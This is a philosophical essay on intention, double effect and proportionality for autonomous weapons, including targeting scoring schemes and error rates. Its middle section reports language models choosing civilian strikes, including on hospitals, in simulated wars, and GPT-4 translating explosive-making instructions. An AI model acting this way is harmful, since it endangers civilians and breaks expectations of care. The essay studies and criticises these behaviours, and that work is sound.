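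The vehicle system would still be a terrible weapon. It would fire just as readily if the launcher stood among three hundred shoppers, because its scoring deducts nothing for their deaths. It satisfies the conditions on intention and means but takes no account of proportionality. If its designers deducted four points for each civilian death, firing would score minus three, so the system would not fire. The deduction would change when it fires, but any civilian deaths it caused would still be a side effect.

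The result for the panic system depends on what causes the panic. If the noise and smoke of the explosion cause it, the shoppers' deaths count as a side effect, because even if they were certain to die quietly in some other way, the system would still have to fire to cause panic and earn points. The system is like Johnston's attackers, who needed nuclear explosions over a town but did not need anyone to die.

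Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner face this difficulty in a version of the runaway trolley problem. Someone diverts the trolley onto a loop of track, where it will hit a man whose body stops it before it reaches five others. If the model treats the collision and the death as separate events, the person intends to hit the man but not to kill him. If it treats them as one event, the person intends his death. They think the second model suits someone who cannot imagine hitting the man without killing him, which is close to Bennett's test. So the mathematics does not solve the closeness problem, because someone still has to decide which events to treat as separate. Engineers might make the panic system's intended killings count as side effects by describing explosions in more detail in its software, though it would still shell the same people.

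### Mistaken targets and unexpected aims

On Ward and colleagues' account, what an agent intends depends on how it represents the world. The munition's software classed the lorry on the farmland as a launcher. If the munition can intend anything, it intended to destroy that particular object, which the commander had never considered. But it did not intend to hit a civilian lorry, just as a sentry who mistakes a mop for a rifle does not intend to shoot a civilian. Attributing an intention to the machine therefore supplies the aim at this lorry that the commander lacked, but it does not make the driver's death like a death caused by Terror Bomber.

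The test can also reveal that a machine is pursuing something its designers did not expect. Ward and colleagues discuss software that other researchers trained to play a video game in which the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers put the coin directly in front of it, the software still ran to the end. Getting the coin did not change what it did, so it had not been aiming at the coin. Software trained with coins in many places did change its route. Engineers could run a similar test on the munition that learned to recognise the shade of pine trees. If it still dives into the shade after someone else has destroyed the launcher, it was not aiming at launchers.

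The test is harder to interpret with language models, because telling a model that an outcome is certain can also change other things that affect its answer. Ward and colleagues told OpenAI's GPT-4 that a user might be having a heart attack and wanted to know whether to chew aspirin. It told the user to call for emergency help. When they added that an ambulance was on its way, it recommended the aspirin, which suggests that its first answer aimed to get the user help. But GPT-4 also translated French instructions for making an explosive, then refused when the user claimed to already know how to make it. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. More likely, naming the explosive made the model notice the danger or give more weight to avoiding harm.

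### Double effect as a computer program

In *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017) wrote the principle as conditions that a program can check by deriving conclusions from a list of statements. The conditions closely follow Mangan's, but they require the action's overall benefit to exceed a set amount instead of requiring a proportionately grave reason. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord also proposed that the agent should wish it did not have to act, but they left this out of the program because it was too difficult to formalise.

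To check whether a bad effect is a means to a good one, the program removes every statement that mentions the people or things involved in the bad effect. If the good effect no longer follows, the bad effect was a means. By this test, harming the shoppers is a means in the panic system's plan, because there is no panic without them, but not in the vehicle system's plan, because the launcher is still destroyed.

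Both simulations involved a trolley heading towards two people. In one, the agent could switch it to a side track, where it would kill a third person. In the other, the agent could push that person in front of the trolley. The scenarios needed 39 and 38 statements, and each stage of the checking took about a second or less. The program approved the switch and rejected the push, because pushing used the third person's body to stop the trolley.

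This shows that a computer can apply the conditions when someone gives it a complete description of the situation. But the programmers had specified that the agent ought to save the two people, and the program inferred the agent's intention from that obligation, so it did not discover what any system was actually trying to do. It also could not handle uncertainty, which was the problem in the lorry case. If the munition's software had supplied the statement "this is a launcher", a double effect program would have had no basis for ruling out the strike.

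Govindarajulu and Bringsjord accept that nobody can verify that a system satisfies double effect without access to its intentions. They imagine two self-driving cars that must each hit either a person or a dog. Both hit the dog, but one of them has learned to like killing dogs, so only the other satisfies double effect. Asking the cars what they intended would mean trusting them to answer honestly.

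They also deny that we can always work out an agent's intentions from what it values. Most people would value winning a million dollars but don't intend to win it, because they know it is out of reach. The formal tests partly avoid this problem because they depend on why the agent acted, and someone who never buys a lottery ticket has taken no action to explain. But Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner admit that even someone who buys a ticket hopes to win rather than intends to.

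*AI Can Stop Mass Shootings, and More* (Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and Giancola, 2021) later proposed using such a program to check a human user's intentions. In one simulation, an AI system locks the gun of a man who is about to shoot innocent people. In the other, it lets police officers shoot him. The first proof took less than a second and the second took three seconds. A similar check might stop a weapon from firing for a commander who wanted to kill civilians, but it would need accurate information about her intentions. The commander who claims to be hunting launchers while trying to stop all traffic would lie about hers.

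### Language models in simulated wars

*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) tested which targets language models choose. Each simulation had six imaginary countries, all run by the same model, and lasted fourteen turns. On each turn, a country could choose up to three actions from a list of thirty. The list included diplomacy and strikes on military targets, civilian targets, and dual-use targets such as bridges and power stations. Drinkall ran thirty simulations with each of three models.

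| Model | Average civilian strikes per simulation (95% interval) | Simulations with any civilian strike |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1 | 3.47 (2.03–4.91) | About two-thirds |
| GPT-4o | 1.50 (0.41–2.59) | About one-third |
| Gemini-2.5 | 0.90 (0.11–1.69) | About one-sixth |

The average number of strikes differed by a statistically significant amount only between LLaMA-3.1 and Gemini-2.5. The six countries could take up to 252 actions in a simulation, so civilian strikes were a small share of the possible actions. But the civilian targets included hospitals and refugee camps, and the average estimated death toll of strikes on civilian and dual-use targets rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five.

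Drinkall warns that the setup may have encouraged aggression, since half of the available actions were strikes. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so the rates are weak evidence about newer ones. Drinkall also stresses that only humans can break the laws of war, and presents the results as a measure of what models might recommend to people.

These choices differ from the munition's mistake because the models picked from a list that identified the target as a hospital or a refugee camp. Drinkall counted the choices but did not examine the reasons for them, so even if models can have intentions, the counts don't show that they intended to attack civilians. A researcher could rerun a simulation with the enemy's surrender already certain. If the model no longer bombed the hospital, that would be some evidence that it had been bombing it to force a surrender.

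### Whether people see guilty minds in machines

In *Guilty Artificial Minds*, Stuart and Kneer (2021) asked 513 people in the United States about a fertiliser that pollutes groundwater. Depending on the version, the user was a human employee, a company or a robot that could make its own decisions, and either knew about the pollution or did not. In some versions heavy rain prevented any harm, and in others many people became ill.

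Participants attributed knowledge and desire to the robot about as readily as to the human and the company. The researchers also offered more cautious wording, such as that the robot "had information" about the pollution, but people did not prefer it for the robot. Participants tended to disagree that the user wanted to pollute even when it knew about the pollution, so they distinguished knowing about a harm from wanting it, even for a robot.

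When people became ill, participants blamed the robot less than the human or the company, and less than they blamed a robot whose fertiliser had done no harm. Stuart and Kneer suggest that once there are victims, people look for a human who is really responsible. However, participants in the survey reported in *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems* (2020) held AI systems and robots moderately responsible for harm and wanted to punish them.

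Neither study shows that machines have intentions, because people can be wrong about minds. The fertiliser story also differs from war, where the people judging a strike may have lost relatives in it or ordered it themselves.

### Risky agents without intentions

Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, deny that present AI systems have intentions in the way humans do. They worry that people could escape liability by using AI wherever the law requires proof of intent. They propose that the law presume an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of what it does, and that it hold the people who design and use the program to standards such as reasonable care. In their view, nobody should owe less care because they used a machine in place of a human agent.

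Ayres and Balkin argue that the law considers a person's mental state mainly to protect human freedom. For example, people might be afraid to criticise politicians if every honest mistake could count as defamation. An AI program has no freedom to protect, so the law can judge it by its behaviour. Their examples concern defamation and copyright, not war.

Their presumption would erase the distinction between the two targeting systems if it were applied to weapons. The shoppers' deaths are equally foreseeable in both cases, so the law would treat both systems as intending them, much as Sidgwick would. That is reasonable when deciding whether to compensate the families, who have suffered the same loss either way. But an army choosing between the systems should care about the difference, because if everyone leaves the market, the vehicle system can still do its job, while the panic system has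 to find other people to frighten.

Gervais and Nay think that machines' lack of minds is not a good reason to dismiss machine intention, since courts already attribute intent to companies. In their view, legal intent is a tool for assigning responsibility, so a court can treat a machine's conduct as intentional for a particular purpose without deciding whether the machine has a mind. But they too would hold identifiable people responsible for what the machine does, and they oppose making AI systems legal persons.

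### The machine's intention and the commander's

Even if the panic system intends the shoppers' deaths, the commander may intend them too. If an officer orders a soldier to shoot villagers and the soldier obeys, both intend the killings. But if the soldier shoots a farmer over a private grudge, only the soldier intends that killing.

A commander who uses the panic system knowing how it earns points is like the officer who gives the order, because frightening civilians is part of her plan. If the manufacturer told her that the system targets vehicles, and she had good reason to believe this, she is more like the officer whose soldier had a grudge. The machine's intention does not replace hers in either case.

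The comparison with a soldier fails on blame, because a soldier can recognise that the order is murder and refuse it, and he shares the guilt if he obeys. *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI* (2024) asks whose mental state we should judge when someone hands a controversial decision to an AI system to avoid responsibility for it. We might learn what the machine was trying to achieve by judging it, but we would still have to judge the person who decided to use it.

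Bellaby thinks weapons that select targets are unacceptable whether or not they have autonomy. Users of weapons without autonomy are responsible for decisions they can neither control nor reasonably predict, while weapons with autonomy might ignore orders. The second objection seems too strong, because armies rely on soldiers, who can also ignore orders. But armies have long experience of training soldiers and can punish those who disobey.

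If we accept the functional view, the siege system did intend to kill the people in the bread queues, even though the general knew nothing about it. This removes the puzzle of an attack that looks like terror bombing but that nobody intended, though it does not explain what the general did wrong. The people who design and use such a system should investigate its aims as well as its accuracy before they give it guns. They could start by moving the queues in a simulation to see whether the shells follow.

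## The case that intention does not settle whether a strike is permissible

If the artillery system has no aims, the shells falling on the bread queues are no less terrible, and the general has no better excuse for letting them continue. Some philosophers conclude from cases like this that an attacker's aims never determine whether an attack is permissible, even when the attacker is a person.

### The pilot who asks for advice

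Thomson (1991), in *Self-Defense*, imagines a pilot ordered to bomb a town that contains both a munitions factory and a children's hospital. The pilot asks us whether he may drop the bombs. A believer in double effect apparently has to say that he may if he would be aiming at the factory, but not if he would be aiming at the children. Thomson calls this a "queer performance". The pilot would have to answer his question by examining his own intentions, when what matters is what the bombs will do to the factory and the hospital.

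In Thomson's other example, Alfred wants his dying wife to die sooner. He buys what he thinks is poison, but it is the only cure for her illness. Thomson thinks he may obviously give it to her, because she needs it to live. Alfred is gravely at fault for trying to kill her, but people can be at fault while doing something permissible, just as they can do something wrong through no fault of their own.

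Trumbull describes a mission in which two pilots have orders to bomb the same factory, and the bombs will also kill ten children in a nearby school. One pilot is worried about the children, while the other is secretly pleased because he thinks of them as future soldiers. It would be strange to say that the mission is both permissible and impermissible.

If intention doesn't distinguish Strategic Bomber from Terror Bomber, either something else does or they do not differ in principle. Thomson leans towards the second answer. On this view, terror bombing may be wrong because it is mostly, or even always, unnecessary for any acceptable purpose in war, but bombing a factory is also wrong when it is unnecessary. Terror bombing might then be permissible if it were necessary, which many people will find hard to accept.

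### Judging the act and judging the agent

T. M. Scanlon tries to avoid that result in his half of Scanlon and Dancy's *Intention and Permissibility*. He distinguishes between using a moral principle to decide what to do and using it afterwards to criticise how someone decided. If a man breaks a promise to make money, we may say afterwards that he was wrong to treat the money as a good enough reason. But his act was wrong because he had promised.

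Scanlon explains terror bombing in the same way. The rules of discrimination and proportionality allow deadly force only for a military objective, and killing civilians is not one, even if it would shorten the war. Terror bombing is wrong because it lacks this justification, whatever the pilots intend. If a raid would destroy a munitions plant and also demoralise the public by killing people nearby, it is permissible only if destroying the plant would justify it by itself.

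On this view, the vehicle system and the panic system would get the same verdict, because each fires at a launcher beside a market and the verdict depends on whether the launcher is important enough to justify the deaths of three shoppers. The panic does not count in favor of firing, however many points the system assigns to it.

Scanlon accepts that intentions sometimes matter indirectly. If you tell a friend your strategy for winning an election, and she lets you go on talking although she intends to run for the same post, she wrongs you, but only because you are confiding in her on a false assumption. In *Moral Dimensions*, Scanlon (2008) says that intentions also help to predict what someone will do next and affect what an action means to other people. Lillehammer (2010), in *Scanlon on Intention and Permissibility*, explains that for Scanlon we blame people when their reasons for acting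 reveal attitudes that damage their relations with others, and that we can do so even if what they did was permissible.

### The defenders' replies

McMahan (2009), in *Intention, Permissibility, Terrorism, and War*, replies that double effect doesn't require the pilot to examine his own intentions. A conscientious pilot usually has no settled intention until he has worked out what he may do. A pilot who already plans to kill the children can ask whether he may drop the bombs for that purpose, and we can sensibly tell him no. Similarly, Alfred may give his wife the medicine, but he may not give it to her in order to kill her.

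Scanlon objects that Alfred cannot choose to act for a better reason, because people don't choose what they see as reasons. McMahan answers with a man who could save a stranger at almost no cost but is indifferent to the stranger's life. If he has no other reason to help and cannot choose to care, Scanlon's argument seems to imply that he has no duty to help, which is absurd. Lillehammer offers a different kind of counterexample, in which someone tells your friends about your failure in a talent contest purely to humiliate you. It is natural to say this was wrong because of why he did it. The example is persuasive about insults but less so about bombing, because a bomb kills the children whatever the pilot was thinking.

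McMahan also challenges Scanlon's account of terror bombing with a case in which an enemy government will automatically surrender if public support for its unjust war falls below a certain level. A bomber forces the surrender by killing enough civilian supporters of the war. McMahan points out that a military advantage is valuable only as a step towards a just victory. If civilian deaths can be acceptable when they accompany that step, it is hard to see why they become unacceptable when the step isn't needed. Scanlon could reply that these deaths cause the victory, whereas deaths around a bombed factory do not. McMahan doubts that this difference matters unless someone intends the deaths as a means.

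An argument that McMahan credits to Victor Tadros supports this doubt. Suppose an asteroid knocks a runaway trolley onto a side track, where it kills one person instead of five. Suppose instead that the asteroid knocks a large man in front of the trolley, and his body stops it. The death causes the rescue only in the second case, but that doesn't seem to make it any worse. If the artillery system is as mindless as an asteroid, the fact that the deaths in the queues would help to end the siege is not what makes them objectionable.

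McMahan concedes that someone designing morality from scratch might not think of making intention relevant to permissibility. The main argument for its relevance is that it explains many of our firmest judgements, including the one about the two bombers. In a doctoral dissertation, Markoc concludes that intention is irrelevant, mainly because the arguments for its relevance fail. Markoc also rejects several arguments against its relevance, including the complaint that it is odd to consider one's own intentions when deciding what to do.

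### Two matched strikes

Machine selection makes it possible to test part of this dispute. Suppose a loitering munition's camera shows a farmer walking past a rocket launcher. In one version, an officer selects the launcher from the picture, and in the other, software selects it from the same picture. In both, the same commander sent up the munition for the same reason, and the strike destroys the launcher, kills its crew and the farmer, and produces the same military gain.

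The evidence must also match in both versions. A picture's value as evidence depends on how well it is interpreted, so the officer and the software must be equally reliable at recognising launchers and noticing people nearby. The officer has one second to decide, so she has no time to check anything else. The remaining difference is that somebody intended to hit this particular launcher only in the first version.

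It is hard to see how that could make one strike permissible and the other not. The farmer faced the same danger for the same military purpose. The case is similar if the vehicle is a lorry carrying pipes and both the officer and the software mistake it for a launcher. The officer's intention to hit that lorry doesn't make her strike better than the machine's, or worse, because she thought it was a launcher. In both cases, the driver's family could ask how often this mistake happens and why anyone accepted the risk.

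Someone who agrees with the ICRC might insist that the machine's strike is worse because nobody decided that these people should die. But the officer has only one second, so her decision lacks the usual benefits of a human one, such as the chance to notice a surrender or show mercy. Those benefits are good reasons to want an officer at the screen with time to think, but they don't show that her intention to hit this launcher has any value in itself.

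A promise could also make a difference. Suppose the army had dropped leaflets assuring farmers that a soldier checks every target, and the farmer stayed on his land because he believed them. The machine's strike would then break a promise he had relied on. This is like Scanlon's example of the friend, since the absence of a human choice matters only because of what the army led him to expect.

Defenders of double effect need not disagree about the matched pair, although none of those discussed here considers it. McMahan asks only that people not act with wrongful intentions, and nobody does in either strike. Wedgwood (2009), in *Degrees of Double Effect*, defends a version without absolute prohibitions, in which causing harm by carrying out an intention to cause it is worse, other things being equal, than causing it while merely foreseeing it. Nobody in either strike is carrying out an intention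 to kill the farmer. Tadros, as Walen describes his view in *Wrongdoing Without Motives*, holds that it is usually wrong to use other people, meaning to form plans in which they serve as tools for one's own ends, and nobody's plan in either strike uses the farmer in this way.

McMahan's example of a commander choosing between two pilots supports the same conclusion. One pilot has good intentions but would probably be shot down or miss. The other would almost certainly hit the military target, but he would do it only to destroy the children's hospital next to it. McMahan thinks the skilled pilot would act impermissibly, but that the commander may send him anyway if the target is important enough to justify the children's deaths. If so, it would be odd to forbid her to send an equally accurate munition that has no intentions.

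So the intention to hit this particular launcher seems to make no difference to whether the strike is permissible. But both strikes also depend on the commander's intention to destroy launchers, which the test leaves unchanged, so it doesn't prove Thomson right. To test the larger claim, we have to change somebody's purpose. Suppose the officer taps the launcher because she expects the farmer's death to frighten his neighbours into leaving. The evidence, the deaths and the military gain are the same as before.

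Thomson would say that the officer's intention cannot make the strike impermissible, though it shows something terrible about her. McMahan would say that she acts impermissibly, and under Tadros's principle she acts wrongly because she uses the farmer. Wedgwood would count her intention against the strike without necessarily forbidding it. All three defenders of intention's relevance would now consider the machine's strike better than the officer's. If they are right, a strike can be worse because its target was selected with a bad intention, but it need not be worse because its target was selected with no intention at all.

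Another defence of double effect does not rely on what a particular attacker intends. FitzPatrick (2003), in *Acts, intentions, and moral permissibility*, argues that Thomson misunderstands how intentions enter the doctrine, and restates the principle by distinguishing a type of act from a particular instance of it. Some philosophers have proposed that an act is permissible if someone could do it with a good intention. A machine's strike could pass that test even if nobody had selected the target. But critics ask why possible good intentions should count for more than possible bad ones, since someone could also drop the same bombs to kill children.

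### What supports proportionality

The matched strikes may be alike in permissibility only because both are impermissible. Trumbull's objection to killing innocent bystanders applies to both. Most moral philosophers agree that you may not kill an innocent bystander even to save your own life, and Trumbull sees no reason why war should change this.

In an example of Thomson's, a runaway trolley is about to kill you, and you can stop it only by blowing it up with an anti-tank gun, which would also kill someone standing beside the track. Thomson thinks you may not fire. But Strategic Bomber also kills people who happen to be near what he destroys, so if he may drop his bombs, the war must explain why. Thomson suggests that part of the explanation is that more is at stake in a war, but leaves the rest open.

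McMahan thinks the higher stakes fully explain the difference. If the trolley were about to kill five people, most of us would allow one of them to blow it up. On this view, proportionality depends on how much harm the attack prevents, and the farmer's death could be justified if destroying the launcher saved enough people from its rockets.

Trumbull rejects this justification because good consequences do not cancel a person's right to life. Civilians can lose some of their protection by contributing to an unjust war, but any harm to them must be proportionate to their responsibility. Someone who donates blood to an army contributes a little, but hardly enough to deserve death. If the farmer has not contributed to an unjust war, an attack that would foreseeably kill him is wrong whether an officer or a machine selects the launcher.

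Taken strictly, this would rule out most modern warfare. Trumbull nevertheless wants to keep proportionality as a legal rule. If the law banned every attack likely to harm civilians, governments might ignore it or classify anyone who helped the war effort as a combatant, which would expose many more people to direct attack. Governments have less reason to do either when the law allows some incidental harm, so the rule protects civilians as a group even though it permits some wrongful killings.

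Armies could not simply judge each civilian's guilt instead. Trumbull describes a study in which Americans considered a missile strike on Taliban leaders meeting beneath a dormitory, which would also kill forty civilians. They were more willing to approve the strike if the civilians were Afghans than if they were Indians or Americans. They were also more likely to assume that the Afghans were helping the enemy, even though they had been told the civilians were unwitting.

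Trumbull's defence of the law does not show that any particular strike is morally justified. The law weighs civilian deaths against military advantage whether or not the war is just, so an aggressor can use progress in an unjust war to justify those deaths. If our commander is fighting for the aggressor, destroying the launcher may do no good, even though it is a military advantage under the law.

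Trumbull's own examples also suggest that numbers matter to some extent. In one, two pilots are about to bomb a factory, which will kill ten children in a nearby school, and another crew will bomb it if they turn back. They could first drop a small bomb on the school, which would probably kill one child and make the others run to safety. Trumbull does not call this permissible, but thinks it would be better than killing all ten, even though the pilots would be using the child's death as a means. One can therefore prefer the attack that kills fewer innocent people and still deny that either is justified.

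### Blame, trust and risk

If Thomson is right, the officer who wants to frighten the farmer's neighbours may be acting permissibly when she strikes the launcher, but we can still blame her. The villagers have good reason to hate her for it. They cannot sensibly hate the software, though they might sensibly hate a commander who knew that people used the road and never considered them when she set the zone.

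Intentions also help us judge whom to trust. If two launchers were equally important, the officer who wants to frighten people might choose the one with more civilians around it. Her superiors should take her off the job even if her first strike was permissible. Software has no such wish unless somebody builds in an aim like the panic system's. But the commander still decides where to send the munition and what counts as success, so her intentions remain important evidence about the next attack.

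The philosopher Holton observes that war can corrupt people's judgement in the heat of the moment, and that they can protect themselves by making moral resolutions beforehand. A commander might resolve never to send munitions over a village. She could also programme that limit into the munition, so that it would hold even if an attack on her own troops left her wanting revenge.

The commander still has to decide whether to launch, and it is harder for her than for Thomson's pilot to judge what the strike will do. The pilot knows there is a hospital next to the factory, but the commander doesn't know what will be on the road. According to McMahan, Thomson thinks a person's beliefs are as irrelevant to permissibility as their intentions. On that view, whether the launch was permissible could depend on facts the commander had no way of knowing.

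McMahan distinguishes between what is permissible given the facts, given the available evidence and given what the person believes. Suppose a munition destroys a launcher and harms no civilians, although the commander had good reason to expect it to hit several lorries. Firing it may have been permissible given the facts but impermissible given her evidence. She can decide only on the evidence, so she needs to find out how often the munition mistakes a lorry for a launcher and how many lorries use the road.

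## Error rates, foresight and the proportionality judgment

Suppose the manufacturer tells the commander that the munition's software is 90 percent accurate. To judge an attack, she also needs to know how many strikes she is planning, how many people will be near them, and what the manufacturer counted to get that figure.

### A hundred strikes

If an army carries out a hundred strikes on people its software has selected as fighters, and the software is correct 90 percent of the time, the army should expect ten strikes on the wrong person. If the errors are independent, the chance that all hundred selections are correct is 0.9^100, or about 0.00003, so the chance of at least one error is about 0.99997. The chance of between four and sixteen errors is roughly 97 percent.

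In the thirty-seventh strike, considered by itself, the man selected is 90 percent likely to be a fighter, so an officer has good grounds to believe that he is one. She has equally good grounds in the other ninety-nine cases, but she would be foolish to believe that all hundred men are fighters. Philosophers call this the lottery paradox, because someone can reasonably expect each ticket in a large lottery to lose while knowing that one will win.

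Whether she foresees a wrongful death therefore depends on how we describe it. She is almost certain that the campaign will kill some civilians by mistake, but she thinks it unlikely that this particular man is a civilian. She never considered that he might be a plumber on his way home. Two people who disagree about whether she foresaw the death may both be right, because they are describing it at different levels of detail.

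We should assess the risk at the level of the decision we are judging. An officer who approves one strike has to justify a 10 percent risk to one man and the people around him, while a general who approves a campaign of a hundred such strikes has to justify about ten wrongful deaths. Dividing the strikes among more officers does not reduce the expected number of deaths. If ten officers handle ten strikes each, each has a 65 percent chance of making at least one error. If a hundred officers handle one strike each, each can truthfully say that a mistake was unlikely, but the army should still expect ten. The general knew how many strikes there would be, so he cannot say that mistakes were unlikely.

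The near-certainty of at least one error depends on the errors being independent. Suppose the software works perfectly unless the enemy interferes with a sensor, in which case every selection is wrong, and the chance of interference is one in ten. The expected number of errors is still ten, but there is a 90 percent chance of none and a 10 percent chance of a hundred. The general then foresees a small risk of disaster, not that civilians will die by mistake. He might prevent the disaster by checking the results of the first few strikes before ordering the rest.

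### Bystanders who die for nothing

If each strike also kills two bystanders, a planner who ignored errors would expect a hundred strikes to kill a hundred fighters and two hundred civilians. With 90 percent correct selection, the army kills ninety fighters, ten wrongly selected civilians and two hundred bystanders. Twenty of those bystanders die in the strikes on the wrongly selected civilians, so their deaths bring no military advantage.

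Errors therefore reduce the advantage and increase the harm in the proportionality calculation. If *p* is the share of selections that are correct and *b* is the number of bystanders killed in each strike, the number of civilians killed for each fighter killed is (*b* + 1 − *p*) / *p*. The table applies this formula to a hundred strikes with two bystanders each.

| Correct selections | Fighters killed | Wrongly selected civilians killed | Bystanders killed | Civilians killed per fighter |
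|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100 | 0 | 200 | 2.0 |
| 90% | 90 | 10 | 200 | 2.3 |
| 70% | 70 | 30 | 200 | 3.3 |
| 50% | 50 | 50 | 200 | 5.0 |

Misidentification affects proportionality even if we leave the wrongly selected civilians out of the count. Some people will want to do so because they treat these civilians as targets and think discrimination protects them and proportionality does not. Leaving them out makes little difference at 90 percent, because the army still kills two hundred bystanders for ninety fighters, or 2.2 for each.

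The averages in the table can also hide a bad decision. Suppose the army has used up its hundred best candidates and lowers the standard to get a hundred more, of whom only half are fighters. Over both groups, 70 percent of the selections are correct, which may seem tolerable. But lowering the standard adds only the second group, so the army has to justify that decision by the second group alone, where the strikes kill fifty fighters and 250 civilians.

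### What the software is accurate about

So far "90 percent accurate" has meant that 90 percent of the people selected are fighters. A manufacturer could easily use it to mean that the software detects 90 percent of fighters. Suppose that such software also wrongly flags 1 percent of civilians, and that a population of 100,000 includes 2,000 fighters. The software then flags 1,800 fighters and 980 civilians, so only about 65 percent of the 2,780 people flagged are fighters.

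The manufacturer could honestly advertise a detection rate of 90 percent, a false alarm rate of 1 percent, or an overall accuracy of almost 99 percent, since the software classifies 98,820 of the 100,000 people correctly. A commander could not learn from any one of these figures that more than a third of the people on her list are civilians. To work that out, she also needs to know how common fighters are where she uses the software.

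This proportion can change while the software stays the same. If half the fighters leave the area, the software flags 900 fighters and 980 civilians, so just over half of those flagged are civilians. If fighters make up a fifth of the population, as they might near a front line that most civilians have fled, about 96 percent of those flagged are fighters. A test result from one place or month may therefore be badly misleading in another.

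The commander on the farmland has the same problem with vehicles. Suppose there are three launchers in the zone and three hundred lorries pass through while the munitions are searching. If the software recognises 90 percent of launchers and mistakes 1 percent of lorries for them, it should select 2.7 launchers and three lorries on average. A selected vehicle is then slightly more likely to be a lorry than a launcher. Closing the road to most of the traffic would protect the drivers more than a modest improvement in the software would.

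### Before launch or after

A commander can use these calculations to estimate what will happen on average before launching any strikes. But the average can be acceptable even when a particular strike is not. If nine strikes harm no bystanders and the tenth kills twenty, the average is two deaths per strike, but the tenth may still be grossly disproportionate. Someone therefore has to decide when to judge the tenth strike and what information to base that judgment on.

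On Sari's view, verification is unfinished at launch, and nobody can fully judge the tenth strike at activation because the rule of proportionality applies only once there is a specific target. The same is true of the duty to choose, among targets that offer a similar advantage, the one that endangers civilians least, because nobody can compare the targets until the machine has found them.

This does not excuse the commander. Sari describes three ways in which she could still comply, and each has a drawback. The weapon could send enough sensor data for a human to judge each strike, which would slow the attack. It could make the judgement itself, but most experts think that current systems cannot weigh lives against military advantage in context. Or it could break off whenever it detects civilians nearby. This requires less advanced technology but would make the weapon useless in many places,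 and it is harder to avoid all damage to civilian property than to avoid people.

The ICRC treats each possible strike as an attack that begins when the user activates the weapon, and it wants her to assess every one in advance. To be satisfied that all of them would be proportionate, she would have to keep the weapon away from civilians and limit the number of strikes and the area and duration of the weapon's operation.

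The ICRC is strict in applying this to errors. It regards using a weapon against troop carriers as an indiscriminate attack if civilian vehicles in the area could reasonably be expected to trigger strikes. It takes the same view of activating a weapon without knowing what else might set it off, which it compares to "blind firing". By this standard, the commander on the farmland was wrong to launch if she expected lorries like the driver's, or if she had no idea what besides a launcher might trigger the munitions.

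Sari replies that if only humans may make the legal judgements, as the ICRC holds, and one of them concerns an object that nobody has found yet, then no autonomous weapon could ever be lawful. The ICRC does not say this, and the alternative is to accept that a machine may carry out part of the judgement. Sari's argument is convincing about verification, but it is compatible with the ICRC's practical advice. A commander has to rule out more before launch when the weapon can judge less afterwards.

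Neither position allows a commander to rely on averages alone, though the ICRC accepts that she may sometimes consider several strikes together. If she sends loitering munitions against radars as part of a single attack on an air-defence system, she may judge the advantage of destroying each radar in light of the whole attack. When strikes are not connected in this way, she must weigh each one separately. A hundred strikes, each on a different junior fighter at home, would seem to be unconnected, so ninety-nine proportionate strikes could not make up for a disproportionate one.

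Error rates also affect how sure an attacker has to be. Sari thinks the required level of certainty should depend on the military advantage and the danger of misidentification, rather than be the same for every attack. A 60 percent chance that an object is a launcher about to fire on a town might be enough if the object would otherwise be an abandoned lorry, but would hardly be enough if it would otherwise be a school bus.

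### Setting limits in advance

In a 2023 article, the philosopher Maciej Zając proposed three ways for autonomous weapons to comply with proportionality. Armies could use them only where there are no civilians. Human commanders could judge proportionality beforehand for a particular target. Or, in conventional warfare, commanders could specify how much civilian harm the destruction of each type of enemy equipment would justify. Zając thinks these methods would cover most of the important tasks in a conventional war.

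The price tag, a limit on the civilian deaths that destroying a target would justify, is the most useful of these proposals for a weapon that searches an area, but also the most exposed to error. Suppose the commander sets the limit for a launcher at five deaths. That limit assumes the object is a launcher. If the chance that it is one is only 47 percent, as in the example with three hundred lorries, the expected advantage justifies about 2.4 deaths. The weapon would have to lower its limit as its confidence fell, and its stated confidence would have to match how often it is right. The value of a launcher can also change during a long mission. One that threatens an advancing column in the morning may matter much less after the column has passed.

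In *Artificial Intelligence and The Just War Proportionality Principle*, Chapa (2024) focuses more on what the commander knows. Chapa, who works for the US Department of the Air Force, distinguishes the available evidence from the facts, as McMahan also does. In one example, a commander has two ways to achieve an aim that would justify ten civilian deaths but not a hundred. She chooses the one she reasonably expects to kill ten, but it kills a hundred. Her choice was permissible given her evidence but not given the facts.

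Chapa points out that the commander's armed forces could have given her better information long before the attack, and that a commander who tries to obey the rule will cause less harm if she can predict the harm more accurately. Chapa concludes that armed forces have a moral duty to reduce the uncertainty that AI systems add, by making the systems easier to understand and teaching commanders how and when the systems fail.

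Chapa supports this with the history of bombing. Analysts measure accuracy by the radius of a circle within which half the bombs fall. That radius was roughly 1,200 feet for American bombers in the Second World War, and laser guidance had reduced it to about 25 feet by the Vietnam War. In a 1944 raid on a Japanese steelworks, forty-seven bombers dropped 376 bombs, and only one bomb hit the target area. Proportionality applied to these attacks even though half the bombs fell outside the circle by definition, so a commander had to judge what the bombs would probably do rather than what they would do if everything went well.

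The comparison with AI is only partly helpful. A bomb that misses usually lands near the target, so a commander can draw a circle on a map and see who lives inside it. When software mistakes a lorry for a launcher, the error may occur anywhere in the search area, and the munition may hit the lorry precisely. The commander therefore needs to know which objects the software confuses, as well as how far the munition might miss. Chapa thinks the commander also needs some understanding of how neural networks work, although she can use a laser-guided missile without understanding optics. That understanding would help her suspect errors in unfamiliar conditions, but she would still need to know how many local lorries the software had misidentified in tests.

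Better information also helps only if someone is willing to act on it. In *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2016), Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller address the harder question of how much risk is acceptable. They defend some autonomous weapons against Sparrow's argument about responsibility by asking whether the weapons distribute risk fairly. No bridge is certain to stand, so engineers build to a tolerable level of risk. On their approach, public authorities would set such a level for weapons. A death caused by a failure within that level need not be anyone's fault, but designers, regulators or commanders could be to blame for using a weapon that did not meet it.

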